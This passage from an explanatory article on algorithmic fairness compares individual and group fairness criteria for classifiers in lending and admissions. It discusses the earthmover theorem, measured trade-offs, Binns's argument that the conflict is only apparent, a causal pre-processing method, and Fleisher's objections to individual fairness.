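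| Metric condition for all but a small share of pairs | Not implied, even at an earthmover distance of 0 | Not implied, even at an earthmover distance of 0 |
| Equal chances for everyone with the same true label | Only if base rates match | Yes |
| Equal error rate for each person over many tasks | No | No, but groups' overall error rates match across all tasks together |
| Equal false positive and false negative rates for each person over many tasks | Only if base rates match, and only for all tasks together | For all tasks together, but not on each task |
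| Demographic parity | Yes | No |
| Equalised odds | Only if base rates match | Yes |

### Measured trade-offs

There is less evidence about how large these conflicts are on real data. The review by Benítez-Peña and colleagues lists 16 works that deal with both group and individual fairness. The Adult, COMPAS and German Credit datasets each appear in about half of these works, and nine of the works have public code. Only one systematically compares fairness, accuracy and the computation required.

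The most common approach adds two penalties to the training loss:

prediction loss + λ₁ · (gap between groups) + λ₂ · (inconsistency between similar people).

A developer can vary the weights λ₁ and λ₂ to see how much improving one kind of fairness reduces the other, but the review found little guidance on how to choose them. It reports that improving group fairness can worsen individual fairness in practice, though both sometimes improve together. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* also found that enforcing group parity lowered individual fairness in a test on the Adult data.

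The usual measure of individual fairness complicates these comparisons. It is the difference between the decision for a person and the average decision for her nearest neighbours, who are matched on attributes other than the protected ones. A classifier that refuses everyone gets a perfect score. Any constraint that pushes a model towards giving everyone the same answer can therefore appear to improve both individual and group fairness, so a joint improvement means little unless the model also stays accurate.

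Constraints on individuals can also narrow gaps between groups, and tighter constraints tended to do so in Jung and colleagues' study of 43 students. How much accuracy such constraints lose depends on the data. Zuo and Khalili's randomised thresholds lost little accuracy on credit scores but much more on law school records. These results don't support a general rate at which individual fairness trades off against group fairness.

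Parity often reduces consistency because, when a single cut-off gives two groups different approval rates, the natural way to equalise the rates is to use two cut-offs. In the earlier post-processing example, the cut-offs were 0.55 for group a and 0.45 for group b, so someone with a 50% chance of repaying got a loan only if they belonged to group b. Benítez-Peña and colleagues argue more generally that when predictions differ between groups, any adjustment that achieves parity must treat some people with identical predictions differently. This is true of most adjustments a bank would want to make, but not of all, because approving everyone also achieves parity. The argument also assumes that two people with the same prediction are alike in every way that matters.

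### Is the conflict only apparent?

Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, challenges the assumption that the two conflict. He argues that people who disagree about individual and group measures usually disagree about why groups differ. Someone who thinks the differences come from personal choices can express this view with either kind of measure, and so can someone who blames unjust social structures.

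| Why groups differ | Individual measure | Group measure |
|---|---|---|
| Personal choices | Similarity metric based on raw features | Equal calibration |
| Unjust structures | Similarity metric adjusted for group | Demographic parity |

Binns's main example is college admissions. Suppose a college concludes that applicants from group A face adversity that lowers their test scores by 100 points on average. It can require parity between the groups, or it can count someone from group A with a score of 1500 as similar to someone from group B with 1600. Either way, an applicant from group B may lose a place to someone with a lower score. Binns thinks the applicant can't call this unfair without disputing the college's view about adversity.

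He gives a similar example about lending. A bank finds that women have worse repayment records, partly because clerks were more lenient with men about deadlines and partly because more women were single parents with unpredictable expenses. The bank could correct for this by reweighting the data to bring the groups closer to parity, or by adjusting women's records before measuring similarity.

The earthmover theorem makes this argument more precise. Suppose group B's scores have the same distribution as group A's but are 100 points higher, and the metric counts 100 points as a distance of 0.05. The raw metric allows a gap of up to 5 percentage points in admission rates. If the college adds 100 points to every score in group A, the earthmover distance becomes zero and the metric condition implies parity. Dwork and colleagues suggested adjusting the metric this way, arguing that a score may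 not reflect potential left undeveloped by unequal access to resources.

The theorem also covers cases between Binns's two extremes. If the college thinks adversity explains only half of the difference, it can add 50 points and allow a gap of up to 2.5 points. Exact parity would then be stricter than the college's view of the facts requires.

Binns shows that it is possible to care about both groups and individuals, but the measures are not interchangeable. For example, equal calibration allows a bank to give everyone in a neighbourhood the same average score, whereas the raw metric may require the bank to distinguish between neighbours only gradually and to treat similar people in different neighbourhoods alike. Binns also acknowledges that people disagree about what causes group differences. The evidence may not settle the matter, and a college that can't choose between the two explanations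 still has to make a trade-off.

In *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025) base a method on the second row of Binns's table. They model a fictitious world in which protected attributes have no direct or indirect causal effect on the outcome. Base rates in that world are equal by construction, and a predictor trained on its data satisfies demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive parity at the same time. The predictor also treats people alike if they would be alike in that world. Since nobody can observe that world, they approximate it by adjusting the features and outcomes in real data. They report that models trained on the adjusted data satisfied the group criteria without losing accuracy, both in simulations and on US mortgage records.

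Accuracy here means accuracy at predicting the adjusted outcomes. But a bank lends in the actual world, where an applicant who would have repaid without discrimination may still default because of it. The bank, the state or the borrower has to bear the cost of that default. The method also depends on a causal model of how gender or race affects income, debt and repayment, and people who disagree about the causes of group differences will probably disagree about that model too.

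Binns also rejects the idea that individual fairness treats people as individuals in a deeper sense. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer describes a principle of individualised justice, under which a judge should assess each case on its own merits, without generalising from similar ones. A classifier that satisfies the metric condition still generalises, because it gives everyone with the same features the same prediction. Binns writes that individual fairness resembles a group criterion with very small groups in this respect.

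Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues distinguish individual from group fairness differently in *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?*. They argue that fairness notions should rest on comparisons, and that finite evidence should be enough to prove any violation of individual fairness. The metric condition meets this standard because one pair of identical people with different chances of a given outcome proves a violation. However, a finite sample from an unlimited population can only make it very likely, not certain, that two groups' true error rates differ.

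### Fleisher's criticism of individual fairness

Some proponents of individual fairness treat it as the definition of fairness. *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* (Fleisher, 2021) raises four objections to this view. The simplest is that treating similar people similarly isn't enough to make decisions fair. A college that rejects every applicant treats similar applicants similarly, but those who could have succeeded there can complain of unfairness. Defendants can make the same complaint if a court starts with consistent risk scores and then raises them all by the same amount for no reason.

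A defender could reply, as Jung and colleagues do, that the rejected applicants suffer injustice rather than unfairness, because nobody gets better treatment than they do. Even without that reply, the objection doesn't favour group criteria, because rejecting everyone also satisfies demographic parity and equalised odds. The rejected applicants need a cap on errors, or at least an institution that cares about accuracy.

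Fleisher's second objection is that the people who supply the metric may share a bias, which is a problem for learned metrics in particular. A regulator who publishes a metric may be biased too, but others can inspect and criticise it.

The third objection is that the metric depends on earlier moral judgements. In Fleisher's example, two college applicants have similar grades and test scores, and an algorithm gives the one from the wealthier family a score of 0.9 and the other 0.7. This violates the condition only if the metric ignores family wealth, and leaving wealth out already assumes that it would be unfair to consider it. Individual fairness therefore can't define fairness without circularity. The objection is less damaging to the condition as a practical constraint, because group criteria also depend on earlier judgements about which groups to protect and which rates to equalise. But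 a metric requires many more such judgements, since it has to compare every pair of people.

Finally, Fleisher argues that some values have no common measure. Suppose a college can't decide between a gifted musician and a gifted scientist. If they were equal on a single scale, a slightly better exam result for one of them would settle the choice. Often it doesn't, which suggests that no such scale exists. Fleisher concludes that a single number can't express how similar the two applicants are.

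This objection is strongest when a metric has to equate some number of exam points with some amount of musical talent. But a metric doesn't have to rank people, and a college could set the distance to 1 for pairs it can't compare. The condition would then place no direct limit on how differently the college treats the musician and the scientist, while still requiring it to treat two similar musicians alike. However, this may increase the earthmover distance between groups. If one group contains more musicians and the other more scientists, the college could favour one group heavily without violating the condition.

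Fleisher also criticises the merit-based version of individual fairness from Joseph and colleagues. Where oppression affects who acquires qualifications, a rule that follows qualifications is likely to reproduce the effects of that oppression. Citing Johnson and Jordan, he also notes a problem with strict consistency in law, which forbids sharp limits such as a minimum driving age because someone a day too young is almost identical to someone just old enough. Society accepts that inconsistency because a clear rule is useful, and a bank could defend a fixed credit cut-off in the same way. Fleisher concludes that individual fairness should be one tool among several, used together with group criteria.
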